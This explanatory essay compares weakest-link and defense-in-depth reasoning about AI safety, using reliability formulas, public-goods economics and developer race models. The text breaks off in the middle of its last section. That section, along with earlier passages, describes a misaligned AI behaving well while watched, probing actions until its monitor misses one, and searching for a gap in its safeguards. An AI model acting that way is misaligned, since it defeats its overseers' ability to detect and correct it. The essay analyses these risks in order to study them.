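# Weakest-link and defense-in-depth reasoning about AI safety

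## Two ways safety measures can combine

Weakest-link reasoning and defense-in-depth reasoning are two ways of judging how safe a system is when all of its parts are imperfect. Much of the disagreement about whether people can make advanced AI safe comes from the difference between them. Two people can agree on a list of safety measures and on how likely each one is to fail, yet reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how the measures combine. The person using weakest-link reasoning thinks every measure has to hold, and expects disaster because there are so many of them. The person using defense-in-depth reasoning thinks any one measure would be enough, and expects things to go well.

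Some of these measures aim at alignment, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intended. A misaligned system pursues other goals, though it may behave well while people are watching. Other measures are meant for cases where alignment fails, such as a second program that monitors the first one's outputs, security that keeps a system from copying itself to outside computers, or a regulator that can order a shutdown. Each of these measures, including the training methods, is a component, meaning any part of a safety arrangement that can work or fail. A layer is a component meant to stop a failure even when the other components have not. A gap is a condition under which a component fails to protect. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model toward answers that human raters prefer, has a gap wherever the raters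 cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call such a condition a failure mode and hold that every alignment technique has some.

### Series and parallel

The textbook chapter *Reliability* (2002) defines a system's reliability as the probability that it performs its mission successfully, and describes two basic ways a system can depend on its components. What engineers call a series system fails if any one component fails, which is the weakest-link structure in the AI safety debate. A parallel system fails only if every component fails, which is the defense-in-depth structure.

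Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the reliabilities of the components, and let q = 1 − p be the probability that a component fails. The reliability R of the whole is then

Series: R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Parallel: R = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Suppose three components have reliabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. In series, the system works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. In parallel, it fails with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, so it works with probability 0.99.

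Both formulas assume that components fail independently, meaning that one component's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. When components tend to fail together, the series formula underestimates the system's reliability and the parallel formula overestimates it. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page from a software vendor's reliability manual, gives the extreme case of two items that always fail at the same moment, where the pair is exactly as reliable as one item alone.

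Under both definitions, whether components are in series or in parallel depends on what counts as success, not on their physical layout. *Reliability* gives the example of a stereo with a CD player (reliability 0.97), an amplifier (0.99) and two speakers (0.98 each). If the listener needs both speakers, all four components are in series and the stereo works with probability 0.9222. If one speaker is enough, the speakers form a parallel pair inside a series system, and the probability rises to 0.9599. The definition of success can matter in the same way in arguments about AI. A filter for requests about biological weapons and a filter for requests about hacking are in series if the aim is to prevent both kinds of misuse, even though they may look like two layers, because neither filter blocks the requests the other is meant to catch.

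Adding a component in series lowers the reliability of the whole system or leaves it unchanged, while adding a layer in parallel raises it or leaves it unchanged. A series system can therefore never be more reliable than its worst component, and economists often simplify by treating the two reliabilities as equal.

Real arrangements mix the two, and repetition alone can undo much of what layering gains. The parallel arrangement above holds with probability 0.99 on a single occasion. The probability that it holds on all of a hundred independent occasions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is almost as low as for the series arrangement. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) raise this difficulty against the hope of overseeing powerful AI indefinitely, since small risks would build up as many different systems in many places had to stay safe for thousands of years.

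### "Conjunctive" and "disjunctive"

Writers on AI risk often use terms from logic to describe how safety measures combine. A conjunction is true when all of its parts are true, and a disjunction is true when at least one of them is. The same set of measures can be described with either term, depending on whether the writer is counting ways to succeed or ways to fail.

| Structure | Success is | Failure is |
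|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link (series) | conjunctive: every component holds | disjunctive: any one component fails |
| Defense-in-depth (parallel) | disjunctive: any one layer holds | conjunctive: every layer fails |

In debates about AI, "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" usually describe how a disaster could happen. The topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* on EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines a conjunctive risk model as one in which several conditions must all occur for the disaster to happen. The disaster can then be no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive risk model, any one of several conditions is enough to cause the disaster, so it is at least as probable as the most probable condition.

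*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the usual example of a conjunctive model. It lists six claims that must all be true for humans to permanently lose control to AI. Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities to the six and arrived at about 5% by 2070. He called this estimate highly unstable and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The claims work like layers, even though they aren't safety measures, because the catastrophe requires every one of them.

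Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, took the opposite view in a 2022 essay titled *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Soares lists things that have to go right. The state of the world has to allow a safe way of deploying AI, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment in time, and the organization that gets there first has to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. Survival is a conjunction of these conditions, so failing any one of them is enough for ruin, which makes ruin disjunctive. The EA Forum page describes his model in terms of ruin, as a union of conditions, any of which can cause the catastrophe. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* had earlier used "disjunctive" in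 the same sense, to mean that there are many ways of going wrong and each is enough for disaster.

So someone who calls safety disjunctive because any one layer suffices is contradicting Soares, although both use his word. Cappelen and colleagues hold such a view. They name four layers, any one of which would save humanity: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; humanity bans the research; powerful systems turn out to have goals that leave humanity alone; or people reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the result is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The conditional probabilities allow for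 dependence between layers, though someone still has to choose them well. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, thinks 50% is too high for the last layer, since some methods of oversight would themselves rely on aligned AI, and raises the 6.25% estimate to 9.375%.

The form of a list is no evidence about the risk, because anyone can turn one kind of list into the other by negating its items. The substantive assumption in each list is that a single item can decide the outcome. Carlsmith's list implies that one false premise would avert the catastrophe he describes, while Soares's implies that one unmet requirement would bring ruin. A reader can test either list by supposing that each item in turn fails while all the others hold, and asking whether disaster follows. Soares grants that some of his items would not fully pass this test, since a good enough technical solution might make up for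 a badly run organization.

Some estimates combine the two forms. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gets 5.25% from one breakdown of the problem but puts the overall risk at about 25%, arguing that people will probably build a very large number of AGIs and that each is another chance to fail, even if their outcomes are highly correlated.

### Many necessary parts, and a gap that something searches for

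People who speak of a "weakest link" often conflate the claim that many parts must all work with the claim that something is actively looking for the part that doesn't. Only the first applies to a rocket, which has thousands of necessary parts but nobody looking for a bad valve. A burglar who walks around a house trying the windows is an example of the second.

The series formula expresses only the claim about necessary parts. Azaiez and Bier (2004) observed in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* that work applying reliability analysis to security usually treats the threat as static, whereas real attackers may observe the defenses and adapt to them. According to Bier and Abhichandani (2012), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, this adaptation moves the problem from decision theory to game theory, because the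 best defense depends on the best attack and vice versa. Such an attacker is an example of an optimizer, a process that searches for outcomes scoring high on some criterion, whether or not it intends harm. An optimizer is an adversary when getting past the defenses raises its score.

Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, builds the adversary into the mathematics. The reliability of a component stops being a fixed number and depends on the defender's investment in it, t, and the attacker's, T. In the most common version,

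p = tᵐ / (tᵐ + Tᵐ)

where m sets how decisive an advantage in investment is. With m = 1, a defender who invests four times as much as the attacker has a component of reliability 0.8. If the attacker shifts resources until the two investments match, the reliability falls to 0.5, though the defender has changed nothing. In a series system the attacker gains by breaking any component at all, so it can go where the breaking is cheapest, while the defender has to guard every one. In a parallel system the advantage changes sides: the attacker has to get through every layer, and the defender can choose where to concentrate.

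Either claim can therefore be true without the other. Many series systems face no adversary, and an adversary facing a parallel system still has to get through every layer. In Hausken's model, even a series system can be defended against an adversary. If attacking is inefficient enough and m is high enough, the defender keeps the full value of the system and the attacker gets nothing.

Soares's requirements are mostly of the rocket kind. If researchers fail to notice a lethal problem in time, their mistake can be disastrous without anyone exploiting it. A misaligned system that tries one action after another until its monitor misses one is of the burglar kind. Evidence about how well the monitor works may be of little use in judging whether researchers will notice a lethal problem, so anyone who argues that safety is only as good as its weakest component needs to make clear which kind of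 case they mean.

### What hangs on the choice

The structure affects where research money does the most good, as well as how likely success is. Suppose a funder can raise the reliability of one component in the earlier example by 0.1. In series, the money should go to the weakest component, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts overall reliability from 0.36 to 0.432, while perfecting the strongest lifts it only to 0.40. In parallel, the money should go to the strongest, because perfecting it removes the chance of failure entirely, while raising the weakest from 0.5 to 0.6 only cuts that chance from 1% to 0.8%. This assumes that both improvements cost the same, which is unlikely, since the last step to perfection is usually the hardest.

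Dung and Mai call the search for one extremely dependable technique the unitary model of AI safety. They think defense in depth is the better model, because they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Under defense in depth, they would often favor a technique that fails more frequently but under different conditions from the rest over a more dependable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

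Adding a safety measure can sometimes weaken the overall protection. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody moves to ban further development, and a later system gets around the technology and destroys humanity. Engineers call a system coherent if repairing a failed component can never cause a working system to fail, and *Reliability* treats most real systems as coherent. The imagined case is not coherent, because preventing the accident makes a ban less likely. Neither the series nor the parallel formula captures this effect if the reliabilities are treated as fixed. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that some safety work should go into making sure that an accident or near miss leads to a ban, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

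The choice also determines how much a known flaw matters. If a component is necessary, the arrangement is unsafe under any condition where that component fails, until somebody fixes it. A critic who holds every alignment technique to this standard will reject all of them, if Dung and Mai are right that each has failure modes. If the component is one of several layers, the flaw matters less, but only if another layer works under the same condition. Replacing human raters with an AI model does not obviously fix human feedback when good answers are as hard to recognize as to produce, and Dung and Mai mark both methods as vulnerable to that problem. They do not mark representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal activity, as vulnerable to it, so that technique could in principle cover the gap.

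## Minimum, sum and maximum in the economics of shared protection

The series and parallel formulas take the reliability of each component as given. But reliability costs money, and when several people depend on one system, how much each is willing to spend depends on what the others do. Economists treat this as a public goods problem. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe a public good as something available to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for the rest, such as a stable climate. They warn that companies and states may underinvest in AI safety, because each pays for its own precautions but shares the benefit with everybody. Each therefore has a reason to rely on the precautions of others, which economists call free riding.

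### Hirshleifer's three rules

The usual account of free riding assumes that contributions add up. In a 1983 article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they can also combine in other ways. If g₁, …, gₙ are the individual contributions and G is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys, his rules are

Sum: G = g₁ + … + gₙ

Minimum (weakest link): G = min(g₁, …, gₙ)

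Maximum (best shot): G = max(g₁, …, gₙ)

The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example of the sum rule. For the minimum rule, Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant decides how high a dike to build on their own stretch of coast. Once the sea gets over the lowest dike, it floods the whole island. He also gave the example of a chain in which each member of the community is responsible for one link. The maximum rule applies when any one member's effort might secure a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community.

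Hirshleifer concluded that people fall short of the efficient amount least under the minimum rule, more under the sum rule, and most under the maximum rule. (The efficient amount maximizes total benefits minus total costs.) Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, illustrates the reasoning with a game from a textbook that Hirshleifer later co-wrote. Two people can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute.

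| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute | 1 | −1 |
| You do not | 0 | 0 |

Under the minimum rule, someone who expects the other person to contribute does better by contributing too, since holding back would destroy the benefit for both, whereas under the sum rule a person who holds back still enjoys what others provide. Hirshleifer thought the minimum rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

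Brooks objects that the island example doesn't support the theory built on it. An islander who distrusts his neighbor can build a dike around all of his own land, including the inland border, and stay dry whatever the neighbor does. If two people split a square island, the cautious one then has to wall three sides instead of two. This wastes effort, because together they could protect the whole island by walling its four outer sides, but it means that the lowest dike no longer determines how well everyone is protected. The objection limits where the minimum rule applies to AI. A company can protect itself against some harms, for example by securing its own network against attacks that use AI, but it can't protect itself alone against a catastrophe that reaches everyone, so the minimum rule is safer to assume there.

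### Whether people build to the same height

Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the three rules in laboratory games in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987; journal version 1989). The theory predicts the least free riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. The results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules when players moved in turn, but players who submitted sealed bids simultaneously made only partial progress toward the theoretical ideal.

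The order of play matters because the minimum rule has many equilibria, meaning sets of choices that no one can improve on by changing only their own. If all the other dikes are one meter high, building higher is a waste and building lower lets in more of the sea. The same is true if they are all two meters high. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) shows that every common level is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level preferred by whoever wants the least protection. Everyone prefers the highest of these, but people who choose at the same time have to guess which one the others expect. A player who moves first can build high, giving the next player a reason to match.

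With more players the guess gets harder. Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, report that Harrison and Hirshleifer's favorable result came from two-player games, and that groups of three also tend to do well. In larger groups, contributions usually fall quickly to the lowest level allowed. In the standard version of the game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns

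0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest number anyone picked) − 0.1 × (own number)

If everyone picks 7, each earns 1.3, and if everyone picks 1, each earns 0.7. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 earns 0.1. Suppose each of the other players will pick 7 with probability 0.9, and 1 otherwise. With one other player, picking 7 earns 1.18 on average, well above the 0.7 that picking 1 guarantees. With nine others, the probability that all of them pick 7 is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and picking 7 earns about 0.57 on average. A player who trusts each of the nine fairly well should therefore still pick 1, for the same reason that a long series system is unreliable even when its components are good.

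Cartwright and colleagues tried to raise efficiency in groups of four by letting one player choose publicly before the rest. Some groups did much better, but efficiency stayed low in most. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, found almost no free riding under the minimum rule, and players settled on the equilibrium that was best for their group. However, these groups had only three players and were also competing against other groups. Under the maximum rule, the players who valued the prize less left most of the effort to the one who valued it more.

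An agreement on precautions among half a dozen AI developers would therefore involve a group of the size that usually fails in laboratory experiments. Developers can talk to one another before they act, which Cartwright and colleagues list among the things that reduce such failures. But they may not know how much caution costs their rivals. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when each participant's costs are private, even the best equilibrium under the minimum rule is inefficient.

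### Varian's city walls

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applies Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of programmers and administrators. He illustrates the rules with the example of a city's defenses. Under the sum rule, one wall protects the city, and its strength depends on the combined effort of all the builders. Under the minimum rule, the wall varies in height, and the likelihood of a successful defense depends on its lowest point. Under the maximum rule, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

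In the model, agent i makes an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The agent's expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts, and P turns the result into a probability that the system works. P rises with effort, but each further unit adds less than the one before. An agent whose effort makes a difference keeps adding to it until another unit is worth no more than it costs, which happens when vP′(x) = c.

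Under the sum rule, the agent with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, wants the higher total effort and supplies all of it, which leaves the other agent no reason to add any. The same agent makes all the effort under the maximum rule. Under the minimum rule, neither agent gains by making more effort than the other, so even in the best equilibrium the agent with the lower v/c determines the reliability of the whole system.

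The sum and minimum rules can lead to very different reliability. Let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and suppose both agents value a working system at 1, but effort costs one of them 0.1 per unit and the other 0.5. Since P′(x) = e^(−x), an agent with cost c stops adding effort when e^(−x) = c, where reliability is 1 − c. Under the sum rule, the agent with cost 0.1 exerts about 2.30 units of effort, the other exerts none, and reliability is 0.9. Under the minimum rule, the agent with cost 0.5 stops at about 0.69 and the other matches it, so reliability is 0.5. This is the best equilibrium under the minimum rule, but any lower common effort, down to zero, is also an equilibrium.

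Varian's formulas also give the reliability that would maximize the two agents' combined payoff, which makes it possible to check Hirshleifer's claim about underprovision.

| Rule and costs | What the agents provide | What would be best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, costs 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Minimum, costs 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.9 at best | 0.9 |
| Sum, costs 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
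| Minimum, costs 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.5 at best | 0.7 |

Hirshleifer is right when the agents are alike, and the best equilibrium under the minimum rule then has no shortfall. But the shortfall is larger under the minimum rule than under the sum rule when their costs differ this much. His optimistic result therefore depends on the contributors having similar incentives and on their coordinating.

The number of agents also matters if their costs vary. Adding an agent raises reliability under the sum rule if its costs are lower than everyone else's, and lowers reliability under the minimum rule if its costs are higher than everyone else's. Suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. With three agents, expected reliability is 0.8 under the sum rule and 0.6 in the best equilibrium under the minimum rule. With nine agents, the figures are 0.86 and 0.54.

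Varian asks what legal rule would get agents to make the best effort. Under the sum rule, making the agent who can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the others' losses is enough. Strict liability, which makes an agent pay for a failure however careful it was, does not work in general under the minimum rule. An agent who expects full compensation has no reason to take care, and one careless agent is enough to bring the system down. Varian proposes a standard of due care instead. A court sets a level of effort, and if the system fails, agents who fell short of that level pay for the others' losses, while those who met it owe nothing. If the standard is the best common level of effort and each of two agents expects the other to meet it, both will.

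In the worked case, that standard is an effort of about 1.20 from each agent, which raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.7. The low-cost agent's payoff rises from 0.43 to 0.58. The high-cost agent's payoff falls from 0.15 to 0.10, so it would not accept the standard voluntarily, even though their combined payoff rises. For AI, a due-care rule also works only if a court survives the failure and the defendant has enough money to pay. Where a catastrophe might leave neither, somebody would have to enforce the standard in advance, through inspections or licenses.

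### Varian's adversary

Varian then adds an attacker who wants the system to fail, and lets the probability that the system works depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, x − y. Each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d. The defender gains v if the system works, and the attacker gains w if it fails. The side with the lower ratio of cost to benefit prevails. If c/v is less than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If c/v is greater than d/w, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can, and the attacker makes just enough effort to keep it there.

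This fits the intuition that defense depends on relative costs, but the derivation only considers small changes in effort. If P is the exponential function used above, a large attack can be profitable even when a small one is not. For example, suppose the defender has a ratio of 0.1, and the attacker gains 1 from a failure and has costs of 0.2 per unit of effort. Varian's rule implies that the attacker should give up, in which case the system still fails one time in ten and the attacker gains 0.1 on average. If the attacker instead matches the defender's effort of 2.30, the system is certain to fail, and the attacker gains about 0.54 after costs. Whether an attacker gives up therefore depends on how reliability falls under heavy attack, as well as on the two ratios.

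Varian's attacker also cannot choose where to attack, because its effort is a single number subtracted from the defender's. The model is therefore of little use for analyzing an optimizer that looks for a gap. Later games between attackers and defenders let the attacker choose, and Kovenock and Roberson take the term "weakest link" for such games from Hirshleifer's dike example.

### Efforts and probabilities

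Hirshleifer's minimum and maximum rules combine people's efforts, while the series and parallel formulas combine probabilities that parts will fail. The rules and the formulas give different answers for the three components in the earlier example, which have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. So the minimum and maximum rules can't be directly equated with weakest-link reasoning and defense in depth in the AI debate.

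| How the components combine | Reliability | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Series, independent failures | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Parallel, independent failures | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two weaker layers add nothing under the maximum rule, which counts only the strongest layer. Under the parallel formula, they cut the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, because they stop some of the attacks that get past the strongest layer. The case for defense in depth depends on this compounding effect, which the maximum rule leaves out.

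The minimum and maximum are exact when one shared condition decides every failure. Suppose the three reliabilities belong to three dikes of different heights that face the same sea and hold in 90%, 80% and 50% of years, depending only on the height of the water. If they stand side by side around the island, the other two hold whenever the lowest one does, so the island stays dry in 50% of years, rather than the 36% that the independent formula gives. If they stand one behind another, any flood that gets over the highest dike also gets over the other two, so the land behind them stays dry in 90% of years rather than 99%. The independent formulas are right when each dike fails for its own reasons, such as a crack or a gate that someone left open.

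Independent layers behave more like the sum rule. If each of three layers fails with probability e^(−x), where x is the effort put into it, then all three fail together with probability e^(−(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)), which depends only on the total effort. Reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 correspond to efforts of 2.30, 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to 4.61 and give a combined reliability of 0.99.

When different organizations build the layers of a defense in depth, the sum rule gives them an incentive to free ride. Suppose an AI developer and a cloud provider could each add an independent safeguard, at the costs of 0.1 and 0.5 from the worked case. The developer builds a safeguard with reliability 0.9, and the provider relies on it and builds nothing, so the system has only one of its two planned layers.

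An arrangement may also fall between the pure rules. Cornes and Hartley study a family of formulas that includes

G = (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1 this formula gives the sum, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches the minimum. At ρ = −1, contributions of 1 and 4 produce 0.8. Adding a unit to the weaker contribution raises the result to about 1.33, while adding it to the stronger raises it only to about 0.83. Here the weakest contribution deserves the most attention, but improving the others still helps. Such rules also have only one equilibrium, so contributors don't have to guess which one the others will choose. But Cornes and Hartley find that as the formula approaches the pure minimum, this equilibrium usually does not approach the best one.

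### Rival AI developers

The minimum rule fits AI most directly when the agents are developers and any one of them could cause a catastrophe for everybody. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, makes this application explicitly. Each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, x. A catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance, so its probability depends only on the least careful developer. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and developer i wins with probability

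xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α)

where α measures how decisive a technical lead is. A catastrophe costs each developer 1, and winning is worth πᵢ.

A developer that is more careful than its rivals gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its restrictions until it matches them. All the developers end up at the same level, and the one that most wants to win determines which levels can last. In Hirshleifer's story, the islanders have no reason to want a lower dike than their neighbors. Polborn's developers do have a reason to be slightly less careful than the others, and he concludes that competition considerably weakens Hirshleifer's hopeful result. If everyone else is as reckless as possible, being reckless too is always an equilibrium. For a more careful level x* to last, it has to satisfy

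((N − 1)/N²) × (π/(1 + π/N)) × α ≤ ε(x*)

where π belongs to the developer most eager to win, and ε is roughly the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1%. At a completely safe level, loosening slightly costs nothing and ε is zero. No completely safe level can therefore last if even one developer values winning at all. If α is high enough, every developer drops its restrictions entirely, even when all of them care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

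In this model, competing developers are more cautious when they have more rivals. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and α is 1, the left side is about 0.024 for two developers and 0.009 for ten, so ten developers stop loosening at a safer point. Polborn explains that a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are many competitors. Two developers are the worst case as long as the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, although a single developer would be safer still.

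*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, more labs make each one race harder, provided that the total hazard at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs. Each lab's research adds to a shared hazard, so restraint by one lab does some good, but much less than a rule that binds them all. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. The model also suggests a limit to safety standards of Varian's kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 agreement with leading AI companies, provides for safety audits but does not restrict speed. In the model, it does not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from speeding up.

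Researchers disagree about whether fear of catastrophe restrains developers at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss falls on winners and losers alike, so it gives no one a reason to prefer losing, and developers race however large the loss is. In Polborn's model, the size of the loss matters because a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's makes the catastrophe more likely for itself too. The difference depends on whether a developer believes its own choice changes the overall risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms whose danger depends on how far the leader's capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises gradually. When the hazard is low, the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind it considers keeps them moving together at a safe pace. Faster progress on safety does not remove the racing equilibrium,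 even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

All of this depends on which developers' precautions count. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in which only the winner's level of safety determines the risk, so a careless developer that loses the race does no harm. Suppose three developers have systems that would be safe with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If only the winner's system matters, the chance of avoiding disaster is the winner's probability. If all three release their systems and one shared unknown determines whether they are dangerous, as in Polborn's model, the chance is 0.5. If all three release them and their failures are independent, it is 0.36.

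The last case also makes Polborn's result about numbers less reassuring. Two developers whose systems are each safe with probability 0.9 would both avoid disaster with probability 0.81. Ten developers who are more careful, each at 0.97, would all avoid it with probability of only about 0.74.

Other contributions to AI safety follow different rules from restraint. Detecting deception is closer to the maximum rule, because if one lab publishes a method that every other lab can use, the best available method matters more than the worst. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state might supply some global public goods alone because it gains enough from them to pay the whole cost. A state could fund research this way. But under the minimum rule, a state cannot supply restraint on behalf of a reckless developer elsewhere, and spending more on its own precautions achieves nothing unless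 that also changes what the developer does.

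## Why an optimizer may find the one remaining gap

A capable AI system that acts as an optimizer might look for a gap in its safeguards, or at least behave as if it were looking, whereas a developer that takes too few precautions can cause a catastrophe without looking for one. If the system's best-scoring option depends on a gap, it will use the gap, however small. This is the main reason to apply weakest-link reasoning even to safeguards with several layers.

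### Chance and search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the difference between chance and search in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue from 2017. A program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. If a billion inputs arrive every second, chosen without regard to whether they cause misbehavior, the program will not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input from how the code behaves.

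When one of the characters concludes that security is hard because the adversary may be cleverer than the programmer, the other, a security professional, replies, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Anything that selects strongly for certain outcomes can push a program into states its designers never imagined. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the example of students who raise their grade average by taking easier courses. They aren't trying to harm the school, but their grades become a worse measure of what they have learned.

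Yudkowsky has also compared security with ordinary engineering. A bridge builder has to find a design that stays up, while a security designer has to find one that survives every attack an opponent could think of. If a bridge stands, its design works, but a system that has survived every attack so far may still fail against a new one.

The same reasoning applies to layers. Suppose each of three layers fails on one input in a hundred, and they fail independently, so that all three fail together on one input in a million. The probability that at least one of n random inputs gets through is

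1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

For a thousand inputs this is about 0.1%, and for ten million it is 99.995%. A fourth layer of the same quality would bring the second figure down to about 10%. But an optimizer that could examine every input, and that scored higher by getting through, would succeed with either three layers or four. It would fail only if no input got past every layer, so the size of the overlap between the gaps doesn't matter against a perfect search.

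### The argument in five premises

Real systems cannot search perfectly, so the argument needs several further assumptions:

1. Some gap remains, so that at least one option gets past every safeguard.
2. The system searches over a very large number of options.
3. Some option that uses the gap scores higher on what the system pursues than any option that doesn't.
4. The search is strong enough to reach such an option.
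5. Using the gap once is enough for disaster.

Disaster follows if all five premises are true, so the argument for weakest-link reasoning is a conjunction. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of disaster by this route at about 33%.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument of this kind about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses every person at almost every mental task. According to Kraus's critical review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), the book compares the problem with three kinds of engineering. Defects in space probes often appear only after launch, reactions in a nuclear reactor can escalate faster than people can respond, and cybersecurity has to withstand any strange case that an intelligent adversary might exploit.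 With superintelligence, the adversary could be the system that the safeguards surround.

Kraus finds these comparisons informative but inconclusive, because AI has no clear precedent. He thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

### Whether some gap remains

Ordinary testing gives weak evidence that there are no gaps. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the 2017 dialogue, explains that programmers usually fix the bugs that affect a noticeable share of users and then release the product. This leaves the holes that show up only when something selects for them.

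*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this premise for an AI system's values. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people value each one between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the system's values differ from people's in at most a certain fraction of the states. If people consider no state perfect, one wrongly valued state is enough to make a catastrophic system possible.

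Their example is a system that controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one train turn, depending on which one, and 0 to making both turn, which causes a crash. A system could agree about the first three outcomes but give the crash a value of 1. It would pass any test that tolerates errors in a quarter of the states and would still crash the trains. With ten switches there would be 1,024 outcomes, so a system could be right about 99.9% of them and still choose the worst. If people consider some states perfect, less accuracy is needed to rule out a catastrophe, because a catastrophic system would have to be wrong about all of those states and at least one more.

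This proves that catastrophic values can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their catastrophic example is rather unnatural in a continuous version of the model, where it closely matches human values except for a thin spike at the worst state. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each set of values.

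Designers can also remove some gaps entirely by letting a system use only methods an operator has approved, as Yudkowsky recommends, instead of listing forbidden methods. This blocks even methods nobody has thought of. But an approved method may still have effects the operator did not foresee, so it is hard to know that no gap is left.

### Whether the system searches

Not every AI system is an optimizer in a worrying sense. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions directly. A system that learns to imitate people has the second kind, and it has little reason to come up with a strange action that no person would take.

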